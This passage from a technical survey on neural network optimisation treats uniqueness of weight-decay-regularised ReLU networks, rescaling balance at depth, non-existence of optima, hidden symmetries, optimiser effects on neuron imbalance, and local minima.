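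Nakhleh and Nowak prove that, for any data set, the optimal function is unique for all but finitely many values of p between 0 and 1. They first show that optimal functions can differ only where the data bend the same way at three or more points in a row. On such a stretch, each middle segment must pass through a data point, and its slope must lie between the slopes of the two lines joining that point to its neighbours. The possible slopes therefore form a box. The cost is strictly concave on this box, so only corners can minimise it. A box has finitely many corners, and two corners with different sets of kink sizes can have the same cost for only finitely many p.

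Symmetric data are an exception, because two corners can have the same kink sizes. One example is the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on y = x². One optimal function has a kink of size 2 at x = −1 and a kink of size 4 at x = ½. Its mirror image has a kink of size 4 at x = −½ and a kink of size 2 at x = 1. Both have a penalty of 2^p + 4^p for every p, but at x = ½ the first function equals −½ and the second equals ½. Nakhleh and Nowak count such functions as one solution.

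The optimal functions for p below 1 are also optimal for p = 1, so the new penalty selects from the functions that were tied under weight decay with unpenalised biases. The optimal functions for p below 1 have at most n − 2 kinks, and for small enough p they have the fewest kinks of any interpolator. If the data never bend the same way at more than two points in a row, they have the fewest kinks for every p below 1.

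For networks with more than one input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that when p is small enough, every optimal network has the fewest non-zero incoming weights and biases among its active neurons. They do not prove that the learned function is unique, and their proof gives no efficient way to find how small p must be.

### Classification with one input

Drabik and colleagues settle the corresponding questions for classification with labels 1 and −1. The network only has to satisfy y_j·f(x_j) ≥ 1 at every training input, so it can overshoot the labels. The sorted inputs form segments, each with a single label, and the label switches from one segment to the next. The theorem assumes that all inputs in the first two segments are below zero and all inputs in the last two are above zero, which requires at least three switches.

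With unpenalised biases, the minimum-norm functions are exactly those that satisfy two conditions:

- At every switch, the function equals the label at the two inputs on either side.
- All kinks lie within the middle segments. They bend the function upwards in segments labelled −1 and downwards in segments labelled 1.

When the biases are penalised, only one of these functions is optimal. It has exactly one kink in each middle segment, the fewest that can separate the classes. This proves a conjecture by Boursier and Flammarion.

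For example, suppose the inputs −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2 have labels 1, −1, −1, 1 and −1. The slope must rise from −2 to 1 between x = −2 and x = −1. With unpenalised biases, a pair of kinks at x = −2 and x = −1 has a total penalty of 3, and so does a single kink at x = −5/3. With penalised biases, the single kink has a penalty of 5.83 and the pair has a penalty of 5.89.

The optimal functions can differ in how far their output is from zero, but they all predict the same class everywhere. In a segment labelled −1, an optimal function starts and ends at −1 and bends only upwards, so it stays at or below −1 in between. The reverse holds in segments labelled 1. Between neighbouring inputs with different labels, the function is a straight line from one label to the other, so the class boundary is exactly halfway between them. The tie matters much more in the example with two inputs, where the tied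 functions put the same point in opposite classes.

The free linear term does not change the optimal functions here, whereas in regression removing it can create a continuum of them. It does make the problem easier to optimise. Drabik and colleagues prove that with it, every KKT point of the norm-minimisation problem (a setting that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained minimum) is globally optimal. Without it, KKT points that are not globally optimal can exist. For example, for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels and unpenalised biases, the lowest objective value is 6, but other KKT points have values of 7 and 11.

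The results carry over to the logistic loss with weak enough weight decay, except in two respects. At a switch, the outputs on either side no longer equal the labels, though the data and the penalty strength still determine them uniquely. If the biases are unpenalised, all the kinks in a middle segment must also lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. Otherwise the function could move further to the correct side at an input between two kinks, which would lower the loss without raising the penalty. Suppose the regularised solutions are rescaled so that their smallest value of y_j·f(x_j) is 1. As the penalty goes to zero, they can therefore approach only some of the minimum-norm functions, and Drabik and colleagues conclude that most are not limits of such solutions.

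### How rare ties are

Kim and colleagues conjecture that, when the biases are penalised, almost every data set of n one-dimensional inputs and n targets has only one optimal network, apart from the order of its neurons. The exceptions would have measure zero in the 2n-dimensional space of such data sets, so a data set drawn from a continuous distribution would have probability zero of being one. They argue that a dual problem is unlikely to have enough optimal directions to make the output vectors dependent, but they leave the proof for future work.

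The examples fit the conjecture because their ties depend on the exact positions of the inputs. In the four-point example with two inputs, moving the points with target −1 to (0, 2) and (0, −2) breaks the tie. The function 1 − |t| then fits the data with a penalty of 2, while 2|s| − 1 still has a penalty of 4.

The tie depends much less on the targets. With inputs −√3 and √3, every pair of positive targets has infinitely many minimum-norm interpolators. Small changes to the targets also preserve the tie in the five-point example. The conjecture can therefore hold only for inputs and targets taken together, not for every fixed set of inputs.

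The penalty on the biases is also essential. With unpenalised biases, the tie for the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) remains after any small change to the points, because the slopes between neighbouring points still increase. The set of data sets with ties therefore has positive measure.

Even if true, the conjecture would not rule out ties in data whose inputs take only a few values, such as answers to yes-or-no questions, because all such data sets together can have measure zero.

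### Differences in test accuracy

Mishkin and Pilanci measured how much the choice among optimal networks matters in practice. They trained networks with one hidden layer on ten classification data sets from the UCI repository and searched the set of optimal solutions in four ways. The first search found the solution with the smallest norm in the convex problem, which corresponds to the optimal network whose weights have the smallest sum of fourth powers. The second looked for a corner of the optimal set with a large norm. The third minimised the squared error on validation data, and the fourth minimised it on the test data.

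For each search, the table gives the difference between the best and worst networks in percentage points, largest first, and the median test accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Difference | Smallest norm | Large-norm corner | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse colic | 26 | 75 | 59 | 74 | 85 |
| Parkinson's | 23 | 74 | 74 | 65 | 88 |
| Mammographic | 21 | 77 | 77 | 57 | 78 |
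| Pima diabetes | 20 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 87 |
| Indian liver | 19 | 59 | 59 | 53 | 72 |
| Monks-1 | 17 | 67 | 66 | 49 | 57 |
| Planning | 17 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 70 |
| Heart (Hungarian) | 14 | 75 | 75 | 71 | 85 |
| SPECTF | 8 | 64 | 64 | 56 | 58 |
| Fertility | 5 | 66 | 69 | 65 | 64 |

On the horse colic data, equally optimal networks differed by 26 percentage points. A user could not obtain this gap as an improvement, because the best network was found by a search that used the test data. Without that search, the widest gap is 20 points, on the mammographic data, between the network with the smallest norm and the one chosen with validation data.

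Validation data did not help find the better networks. The validation search had a lower median accuracy than the smallest-norm solution on eight of the ten data sets and a higher one on none. The smallest-norm solution was a safer choice in this experiment, but the test-data search often found much better networks at the same training objective.

Such large optimal sets may still be consistent with the idea that ties are rare. One possible explanation for their size is that some of these data sets, such as Monks-1, contain only categorical inputs, which the conjecture does not cover. Numerical solvers also work to a finite tolerance, so they can treat nearly tied networks as equally good.

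## Networks with more than one hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay determines the scaling of each neuron separately. In a deeper network, the weight connecting two hidden neurons depends on the scaling of both, so the best scaling of each neuron depends on its neighbours. Weight decay still leaves only one best scaling, whatever the depth. However, in deeper networks an optimum may not exist without weight decay, and the convex problem no longer describes the optimal networks.

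### One best scaling at any depth

Let w_ij be the weight from unit i to unit j. Rescaling the hidden neurons by factors c_i multiplies w_ij by c_j/c_i. The inputs, the outputs and the constant 1 that supplies the biases keep a factor of 1. With c_i = e^(t_i), the penalty becomes

(β/2)·Σ w_ij²·e^(2(t_j − t_i)), with the sum running over all non-zero weights.

Each term is the exponential of a linear function of the t_i, so the penalty is convex in them. It has exactly one minimum if every hidden neuron lies on a path of non-zero weights from an input or bias to an output. When the t_i change at constant rates u_i, not all zero, at least one neuron has a non-zero rate. The rate is 0 at both ends of the path through that neuron, so it must increase across at least one weight on the path, and that weight's term grows exponentially. The penalty is therefore strictly convex and eventually grows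 without limit in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each t_j is zero. This derivative is β times the difference between the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights (bias included) and the sum of its squared outgoing weights, so the two sums are equal for every neuron.

Every optimal network satisfies the condition on paths, if we ignore neurons whose weights are all zero, because a neuron with non-zero values in only its incoming or only its outgoing weights would increase the penalty without changing the function, as with one hidden layer. Each rescaling orbit therefore contains at most one optimal network, whatever the depth. The neural balance theorem of Yang and colleagues also covers convolutional networks.

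### A chain of two hidden neurons

The earlier chain with weights 2, 3 and 5 computes 30x for positive x. Balancing the first neuron requires the first two weights to be equal, and balancing the second requires the last two to be equal. When both are balanced, each weight is the cube root of 30, about 3.107, and the sum of squared weights falls from 38 to 28.96.

Larger networks usually have no such formula. Stock, Graham and colleagues balance one layer at a time, sweep through the network repeatedly, and prove that the sweeps converge to the minimum. The sweeps for the chain go as follows.

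| Sweeps | Weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.449, 3.500, 3.500 | 30.49 |
| 2 | 2.928, 3.201, 3.201 | 29.07 |
| 3 | 3.061, 3.130, 3.130 | 28.97 |
| Limit | 3.107, 3.107, 3.107 | 28.96 |

A bias changes the balanced weights. If the first neuron has a bias of 1, its input weight and bias together have squared length 5. After balancing, the input weight is 2.884, the bias is 1.442, and the other two weights are both 3.225. The squared weights are then 8.32, 10.40 and 10.40, and adding the squared bias of 2.08 to the first makes all three equal.

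*Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) derives the general rule by summing the balance condition over a hidden layer. The sum of the squared weights and biases entering the layer equals the sum of the squared weights leaving it. The norm of the weights therefore never decreases from one layer to the next, and without biases it is the same in every layer.

As depth grows, the upper bound on each layer's norm in the smallest-norm network approaches 1. Suppose a network with k layers of weights and no biases fits a set of non-negative targets, and no layer has a norm above B, where B is at least 1. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) extends this network to K layers by adding single-neuron layers at the end and rescaling, so that no layer has a norm above B^(k/K). The smallest-norm K-layer network that fits the targets has a total norm no larger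 than this one's, and its layers have equal norms, so each of them is also at most B^(k/K). For B = 2 and k = 2, the bound is 1.41 with 4 layers and 1.07 with 20.

If the inputs have length at most 1 and some target is at least 1, the layers must on average be able to stretch a vector by a factor of at least 1. A typical layer has a norm of only 1.07, so stretching one direction by that much leaves little weight for any other. Its weight matrix is therefore close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number.

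### When no optimal network exists

Without weight decay, a network with one hidden layer and squared error always has an optimal solution. Martinet and Bungert show that a network with two hidden layers may not have one. They construct a target function of two or more inputs and measure how far a network is from it, in both values and slopes, over a bounded region. Networks with hidden layers of 4 and 6 neurons can make this error arbitrarily small, but never zero. Along any sequence of such networks whose error approaches zero, the weights grow without limit.

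Call the first two inputs s and t. The target needs four first-layer neurons that switch at s = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it also needs the value of t, which would normally take a fifth neuron. Four neurons can imitate the fifth if their boundaries tilt slightly. Wherever both of the neurons below are on,

(max(0, s − 1 + 2ηt) − max(0, s − 2 + ηt) − 1)/η = t.

At s = 4 and t = 0.5, for example, η = 0.1 gives (3.1 − 2.05 − 1)/0.1 = 0.5, and η = 0.01 gives (3.01 − 2.005 − 1)/0.01 = 0.5. A smaller η makes the boundaries closer to vertical and brings the network closer to the target, but dividing by η requires second-layer weights of size 1/η. At η = 0 the boundaries are vertical and the outputs of the four neurons do not depend on t.

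Martinet and Bungert prove that no other choice of four neurons works. In the two-input case, they find twelve points where the target's kinks change direction in a way that a network with one hidden layer can't reproduce. Each of these points must lie on the boundary of a first-layer neuron. Four lines can cover all twelve only if they are the vertical lines at s = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the output of a network with those boundaries doesn't depend on t.

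The result disproves a conjecture by Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender that a uniform limit of ReLU networks of a fixed size is always a network of that size. The AI model Claude derived the original counterexample, which Martinet and Bungert then refined. One more neuron in the first layer is enough to compute the target exactly, so the problem arises because the network is slightly too small. Martinet and Bungert leave the case of finitely many data points open. But a deep network large enough to fit all the targets exactly has an optimal solution with squared error, because the loss can't go below zero.

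Weight decay restores an optimal solution at any depth if the loss is continuous in the weights and bounded below. As with one hidden layer, the penalty on very large weights makes the total loss higher than the zero network's, so we can limit the search to a closed ball. For Martinet and Bungert's target, the regularised solutions grow without limit as β approaches zero, because their error also approaches zero, whereas with one hidden layer they would stay bounded.

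The penalty has to cover every layer to guarantee that a global minimum exists. Ziyin, Li and Meng prove in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that a network of linear units has a global minimum if every layer has a positive penalty strength. They point out that it may have none if the strength is zero for one layer.

### Why the convex problem does not carry over

Take a chain of L positive weights whose product is p, so that it computes px for positive x. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of the squared weights is at least L·p^(2/L), with equality when all the weights are equal. The smallest possible penalty is therefore

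(βL/2)·p^(2/L).

For L = 2 (one hidden layer), the penalty is βp, and the convex problem relies on this proportionality. For L = 3, the penalty is (3β/2)·p^(2/3), which is concave in p. The chains with p = 0 and p = 2 have an average penalty of 1.19β, but the chain halfway between them, with p = 1, has a penalty of 1.5β. Averaging two solutions can therefore give a penalty above the average of their penalties, which breaks the proof that all optimal networks have the same outputs on the training data.

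The conclusion can fail too. For the single data point (1, 1), a network with two hidden layers and no biases minimises

½(p − 1)² + (3β/2)·p^(2/3).

Extra neurons don't help, because the output at x = 1 is at most the product of the three layers' norms. At β = 0.1, the optimal output is 0.896, close to the 0.9 of a network with one hidden layer. As β increases, the optimal output falls to ½ and then jumps to zero at β ≈ 0.397. At that value, the zero network and a network that outputs ½ are both optimal. With one hidden layer, the optimal output is unique for every β and shrinks continuously, reaching zero at β = 1.

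With at least two hidden layers, the zero network is a local minimum for every β > 0. Near zero, the penalty grows with the square of the weights, while the output is a product of three or more weights and so is much smaller. Ziyin and colleagues prove this for linear units. They also show that with one hidden layer, the zero network is either the global minimum or not a minimum at all. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, its performance eventually dropped to that of a trivial model, while a linear regressor's never did.

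### Parallel networks

Some deeper architectures do have an equivalent convex problem. The usual way to derive one is to show that there is no duality gap, meaning that the training problem and its dual have the same optimal value. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, prove that standard linear networks with several outputs and more than one hidden layer have a nonzero gap. The gap disappears if the model sums the outputs of several deep networks in parallel and uses a different penalty. They also prove that standard ReLU networks with two hidden layers have no gap when the training inputs all lie on one line through the origin.

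Kim and colleagues analyse a parallel network in which each sub-network has any number of neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second. They minimise the penalty among networks that fit the data exactly. If A, B and C are the norms of a sub-network's three layers of weights, its penalty is

(A³ + B³ + C³)/3 ≥ A·B·C,

with equality when the norms are equal. The cubic penalty thus still sets the scale of each layer, but the smallest penalty for a sub-network is now proportional to its output, as it is for a neuron in a network with one hidden layer.

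Kim and colleagues prove that the first-layer weights of an optimal parallel network can point in only finitely many directions, which the dual problem determines. There can still be infinitely many optimal networks, because a sub-network can split into scaled copies of itself without changing the total output or penalty. Multiplying all the weights of a sub-network by the cube root of c multiplies both its output and its penalty by c, so the totals stay the same if the copies' values of c add up to one. With ordinary weight decay, splitting a sub-network into two equal halves would raise its penalty by 26 per cent.

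These networks are less powerful than standard ones because no first-layer neuron can feed more than one second-layer neuron. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021), which introduced the convex problem for them, describes them as closer to networks with one hidden layer. Its derivation also fixes the norm of the first-layer weights at 1, which is not common practice. The paper conjectures that weight decay "might not be the proper way of regularizing deep ReLU networks." *Path Regularization* (2021) avoids the constraint by penalising the products of weights along paths. This makes the problem convex, but the penalty is constant on every orbit, so the rescaling tie returns.

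### Hidden symmetries

Depth also creates new ways to change the weights without changing the function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term hidden symmetry for any that permutation and rescaling do not explain. They describe four causes:

- A neuron in a later layer never switches on. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so this happens, for example, if all the neuron's incoming weights and its bias are negative.
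- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later neuron outputs zero wherever some earlier weights make a difference.
- The outputs of a hidden layer always lie in a flat subspace, so different weights in the next layer give the same result.

Weight decay removes many of these ties. If a neuron never switches on, weight decay sets all its weights to zero. As an example of the second cause, max(0, max(0, −x) − u·max(0, x)) is the same function for every u ≥ 0, and weight decay selects u = 0. As an example of the fourth cause, suppose that one neuron's output is always twice another's. A neuron in the next layer with weight a on the smaller output and b on the larger then depends only on a + 2b. If a + 2b has to be 5, the sum of the squared weights is smallest at a = 1 and b = 2. In both examples the equivalent weights form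 a convex set, on which a sum of squares has only one minimum.

Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a positive-volume set of parameter settings has no hidden symmetries. But in every architecture with a hidden layer, the settings with hidden symmetries also take up positive volume. One open question is whether the first result holds when the first hidden layer is wider than the input and the second is narrower.

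One estimate of how common hidden symmetries are comes from counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. A count at the theoretical maximum is consistent with there being no hidden symmetries. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 random weight settings that reached this maximum in networks with as many inputs as neurons in each hidden layer.

| Inputs and neurons per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
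|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 48 | 3 |
| 15 | 66 | 5 |

When the number of inputs stayed at 5, the percentage fell slightly as the hidden layers got wider. Many networks fell short of the maximum by a multiple of the width. A neuron that never switches on would add twice the width to the shortfall, and a pair that is never on together would add 1, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect the other two causes. The networks were untrained and the counts don't take the penalty into account, so they don't show how many ties remain in a network trained with weight decay.

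### How many optimal networks there are

Splitting a neuron in two can leave the network's output and weight decay penalty unchanged at any depth, because both copies can feed the same neurons in the next layer. If an optimal network has a used and an unused neuron in the same hidden layer, there are infinitely many optimal networks, because the used neuron can be split between the two in any proportion.

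Dropout can remove this tie. Ziyin and colleagues found the optimal weights for deep linear networks with one output, weight decay on every layer and random noise in the hidden units, such as dropout produces. The noise increases the loss least when all the neurons in a layer contribute equally, so uneven splits are no longer optimal. The optimal weights are determined by a single number, which solves a polynomial equation, and a choice of sign for each neuron. Two hidden layers of three neurons each allow 64 sign choices, all of which give the same function.

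No comparable description exists for standard deep ReLU networks without dropout. With squared error, the objective consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, so its minimisers form finitely many connected sets. The optimal networks are therefore either finite in number or include a continuum. Nobody has proved at which widths the number is finite, or whether networks without unused neurons usually have finitely many optimal solutions. Rügamer expects a similar argument to apply to deeper networks that have more neurons than they need, but gives the exact description only for one hidden layer.

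It is hard to recognise an optimal deep network. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that the standard first-order conditions hold at local minima and saddle points as well as at global minima. If one training example changes, the new minimum-norm network may have completely different weights. For one of their proofs, they needed specific networks that certainly had minimal norm, so they designed a toy problem in which they could calculate a lower bound on the norm. They then used the fact that the layers have equal norms to find networks that attain this bound.

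## Whether training reaches the balanced solution

Every optimal network under weight decay is balanced, but training starts from random weights that usually are not. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, define the imbalance as

D = ‖w‖² − v².

A neuron's imbalance, D, is zero when the neuron is balanced and positive when its incoming weight vector is longer than its outgoing one. Gradient descent with weight decay drives D towards zero at a calculable rate, but other optimisers change D differently. A network can also be balanced without being optimal.

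### Without weight decay, the starting weights decide

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let L be the training loss without the penalty. Rescaling doesn't change the loss, so L(cw, v/c) is the same for every c > 0, and its derivative at c = 1 is zero:

w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v = 0.

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w and v at the rate −∂L/∂v. The imbalance D therefore changes at the rate −2(w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v), which is zero, so D stays constant throughout training.

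Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron in a fully connected ReLU network of any depth. For convolutional networks, they proved that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers stays constant.

In the one-neuron example with training input 1 and target 1, this law determines one point on the curve wv = 1. The sum of squared weights at that point is √(D² + 4), so it is smallest if the neuron starts balanced.

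| Starting w and v | D | Final w and v | Final sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.272 and 0.786 | 2.24 |
| 3 and 0 | 9 | 3.018 and 0.331 | 9.22 |

Du and colleagues conclude that small starting weights lead to nearly balanced networks, because the difference between the layers' norms starts small and stays small. They argue that this is why the layers of trained networks often have similar norms.

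Common starting weights are not always small in this sense. Kaiming initialisation, for example, draws each weight with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, ‖w‖² starts near 2 and v² near 0.002. Each hidden neuron then has an imbalance of about 2, which gradient flow without weight decay would preserve.

### How fast weight decay removes the imbalance

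Weight decay adds −βw to the rate of change of w and −βv to that of v. The loss terms still cancel, which leaves

dD/dt = −2βD, so D(t) = e^(−2βt)·D(0).

The rate depends only on β, not on the data, the width or the current fit. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law for networks with one input and a penalised bias.

Real training takes steps of a finite size η, the learning rate. One step gives

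w_next = (1 − ηβ)w − η·∂L/∂w and v_next = (1 − ηβ)v − η·∂L/∂v.

If we square both and subtract, the cross terms cancel by the same identity, and the result is exact:

D_next = (1 − ηβ)²·D + η²·(‖∂L/∂w‖² − (∂L/∂v)²).

With η = 0.1 and β = 0.0005, the first term shrinks D by about one part in 10,000 at each step. Ignoring the second term, D halves after about 6,900 steps and reaches 1 per cent of its starting value after about 46,000.

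For 50,000 training images in batches of 128, 10,000 steps are about 26 passes over the data. At a constant learning rate, 200 passes would reduce D to about 0.04 per cent of its starting value. Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, which slows the balancing.

The product ηβ also sets the speed of other slow changes that follow an early fit. One example is grokking, in which networks fit their training data early and generalise only much later. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition over an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. When weight decay was weak, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηβ).

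### Finite steps and minibatch noise

Gradient descent on the full data set can only come to rest at a balanced network. At a resting point, ∂L/∂w = −βw and ∂L/∂v = −βv, and substituting these into the identity gives ‖w‖² = v². The second term in the formula for D_next is then also zero.

Before training comes to rest, this term can push either way. For a neuron with a single output, let s be the sum of the active training inputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. Then ∂L/∂w = v·s and ∂L/∂v = w·s, so the term equals

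η²·(v²‖s‖² − (w·s)²).

With one input and no bias, this is −η²s²D, which reduces the imbalance if the steps are not too large. For a balanced neuron with several inputs, it is zero if s and w lie on the same line and positive otherwise. Finite steps therefore tend to make such a neuron's incoming weight vector slightly too long.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. The formula for D_next still holds exactly, with the batch gradient in place of the full one. However, the batch gradients keep fluctuating even when their average has settled, so the second term never dies out. Over many steps, the average imbalance settles at about

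(η/2β) × the average of ‖∂L/∂w‖² − (∂L/∂v)².

The factor η/2β is 100 for the values above, so an average difference of only 0.01 between the squared gradients would keep D near 1. A lower learning rate brings the neuron closer to balance.

When a network has many outputs, the noise can favour the outgoing weights instead. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) analyses networks trained with SGD and no weight decay. In these networks, an encoder compresses the input into fewer numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from them.

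Once such a network reaches the best possible compression, the remaining error lies entirely in directions that the decoder can't produce. Changing the encoder can't reduce this error, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero for every batch. The decoder's gradient still fluctuates, so each step increases the decoder's squared norm relative to the encoder's, although the network still computes essentially the same function.

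The drift is slow: the number of steps it takes is proportional to the batch size divided by η². It stops because longer decoder weights make the loss more sharply curved, until steps of size η become unstable. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth predict that the squared decoder weights of each hidden unit level off at about 2/η divided by the largest variance in the data, and their simulations match this. For η = 0.01 and a largest variance of 1, that is 200, compared with 1 in a balanced network.

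The proof covers linear units. Preliminary simulations of ReLU autoencoders show a similar drift, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth have not yet explained it. Weight decay would oppose the drift, and the ratio of η to β would again determine how much imbalance remains.

### Adam and AdamW

The widely used Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. As a result, w and v no longer move in proportion to their gradients, so the cancellation behind the conservation law fails.

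Suppose the one-neuron network starts at w = 2 and v = 0.1, so D = 3.99. An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.1 and no weight decay gives w = 2.008 and v = 0.26, which only lowers D to 3.96. Adam's first step moves each weight by about η regardless of the size of its gradient, so it gives w = 2.1 and v = 0.2, which raises D to 4.37.

If we add the L2 penalty to the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running estimate. Weights with large gradients then decay more slowly than others, and the law e^(−2βt) no longer holds. The objective is unchanged, though, so any point where its gradient is zero is balanced. If Adam converges to such a point, it reaches the same scaling.

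AdamW uses decoupled decay. It applies Adam's division to the gradient of the loss alone and shrinks every weight by the fraction ηβ separately. In the one-neuron example, the gradients of w and v stay in a nearly constant ratio, so after the division both weights receive almost the same push ηκ:

w_next = (1 − ηβ)w + ηκ and v_next = (1 − ηβ)v + ηκ.

The difference w − v therefore shrinks by the fraction ηβ at each step, about half as fast as under gradient descent near balance. AdamW's gradient-based update can offset the decay even when the error is tiny, so the output stays close to 1 instead of shrinking to 1 − β.

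With more inputs, AdamW can lead to an unbalanced solution. For a single training example with d non-zero inputs, the same simplified calculation predicts that every incoming weight will have the same magnitude as the outgoing one. The neuron then ends with ‖w‖ = √d·|v|, which is balanced only when d = 1.

Eshima and Yamada compared the optimisers in a setting where theory predicts that the zero network is optimal. They divided the network's output by a factor α, equal to either the width m or its square root, which lowers the penalty strength β needed to make the zero network optimal. If β grows relative to 1/α as the width increases, the zero network is optimal for wide enough networks.

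The experiments used networks with 64 to 16,384 hidden neurons, trained at a learning rate of 0.01 on two data sets. These were Yacht Hydrodynamics, which has six inputs, with squared error, and MNIST with cross-entropy. When β was above 1/α, SGD's weights collapsed to zero, as the theory predicts, while AdamW's did not. This difference appeared across all the widths, output scalings and starting weights tested. In one experiment, the network had 1,024 neurons and α = 1,024, so the collapse under SGD began at a β of around 0.001.

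The division by gradient size may explain AdamW's behaviour. As a weight approaches zero, its decay shrinks in proportion, but the part of the update that comes from the loss does not shrink with the gradient. Eshima and Yamada also cite earlier work that links AdamW to a limit on the largest weight rather than a penalty on the sum of squares.

Decoupling can't be the whole explanation, because Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty did not collapse either when Eshima and Yamada tested it on the yacht data with 128 neurons and a million passes. The zero network was the global minimum of the objective Adam was minimising in this test. The fixed learning rate may be one reason, since Adam's steps need not shrink as the gradient does, but they leave the question open.

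Theorems about optimal networks under weight decay therefore describe the target of SGD much better than the target of AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

### Neurons that line up

Balance fixes the length of a neuron's weights, but in an optimal network the weights must also point in the right directions. Neurons with the same activation pattern and outgoing sign share a direction in such a network. During training, many neurons can turn towards a few shared directions. Xu and colleagues call this condensation and study whether weight decay causes it.

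Their main experiment has 200 neurons, one input and four training points, which come from a function that two neurons can compute. The starting weights are large, so the network can fit the data while its neurons hardly turn. Training then passes through three stages:

- By epoch 447, the network fits the data, but its neurons point in many directions.
- Until about epoch 16,000, weight decay shrinks the neurons' contributions |v|‖w‖.
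- By epoch 80,000, the neurons form two tight groups, and the network closely matches the two-neuron function. Its test error falls long after its training error.

Weight decay causes the turning by keeping the fit slightly imperfect. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards a direction in which its output correlates most strongly with the remaining error, at a speed proportional to |v|/‖w‖. As the weights shrink, the error grows and the pull becomes stronger. Xu and colleagues prove that, for n data points, this correlation peaks in at most 4n directions at any moment.

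Once a balanced neuron stops growing or shrinking, its correlation with the remaining error must equal β, which is the dual condition for a neuron in an optimal network. Optimality also requires that no other direction has a correlation above β, and condensation does not ensure that.

Xu and colleagues rely on assumptions drawn from their experiments, for example that activation patterns stay fixed during part of the second stage. They also saw weight decay with a strength of 0.8 align the query and key weights of a small transformer.

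### Balanced networks that are not optimal

The simplest failure is a neuron that never activates. If the one-neuron network starts at w = −1 and v = 1, its output at the training input is zero and so is the gradient of the data loss. Weight decay shrinks both weights at the same rate, so the neuron stays balanced as it converges to the zero network, which is not optimal for any β below 1.

A network can also get stuck with active neurons. In the earlier two-point example with inputs −√3 and √3, suppose a network's three neurons are all active only at the right-hand point. They can fit that point with an output of 0.95, but the output at the left-hand point is zero. The objective is 0.549, compared with 0.0975 for an optimal network. No small change to the weights activates a neuron at the left-hand point, so this is a local minimum, and every neuron is balanced.

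Kim and colleagues ran gradient descent on this example with 3 and 5 neurons. Some runs reached one of the optimal networks, and others got stuck in suboptimal local minima, though this happened less often with 5 neurons. These suboptimal minima conflict with a remark in the same paper that all local minima are global if the width is at least n + 1, where n + 1 = 3 in this example.

The remark is too strong, as the local minimum above shows. A path leads from that minimum to an optimal network without the objective ever rising, but it starts with a flat stretch. Along this stretch, the three neurons merge into one, which frees the other two to fit the left-hand point. The objective does not fall there, so nothing drives gradient descent across.

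We can estimate how often such failures occur when the starting weights are small and balanced, with random directions and signs. If no neuron with a positive outgoing weight is initially on at the left-hand point, gradient flow never produces one, and the output there never rises above zero. The same holds for the right-hand point. The probability that at least one point initially lacks such a neuron is 65 per cent for 3 neurons, 41 per cent for 5 and 11 per cent for 10.

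### How wide a network must be

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay*, turn this kind of counting into a general width condition. They divide parameter space into regions, in each of which every neuron has a fixed activation pattern and a fixed outgoing sign. For n data points and d inputs, they prove that almost all regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minimum if the width m is at least of the order of

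min(n^d, 2^n)·log(n/ε),

where ε is the fraction of regions that may be exceptions.

The proof uses the fact that some optimal network has at most n + 1 active neurons. If a region includes the patterns and signs of all these neurons, it contains an optimal network. Within a region, the problem is convex in the vectors u_i, so such a region has no bad local minimum. The rest of the proof is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to obtain every item on a list. For 16 data points in 4 dimensions, there are up to 2,304 combinations of pattern and sign. With about 13,400 neurons or more, the proof guarantees good regions in 95 per cent of cases.

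Boursier and colleagues checked this on random data with up to 16 points and 8 dimensions. Nearly all regions contained a global minimum once the width exceeded the number of combinations. Below that width, few did, and the share of regions with a bad local minimum reached about 10 per cent. Earlier work that they cite found that, without weight decay, a width of order n/d is enough to make such regions rare. The regularised problem is harder because the network must fit the data with the smallest possible penalty.

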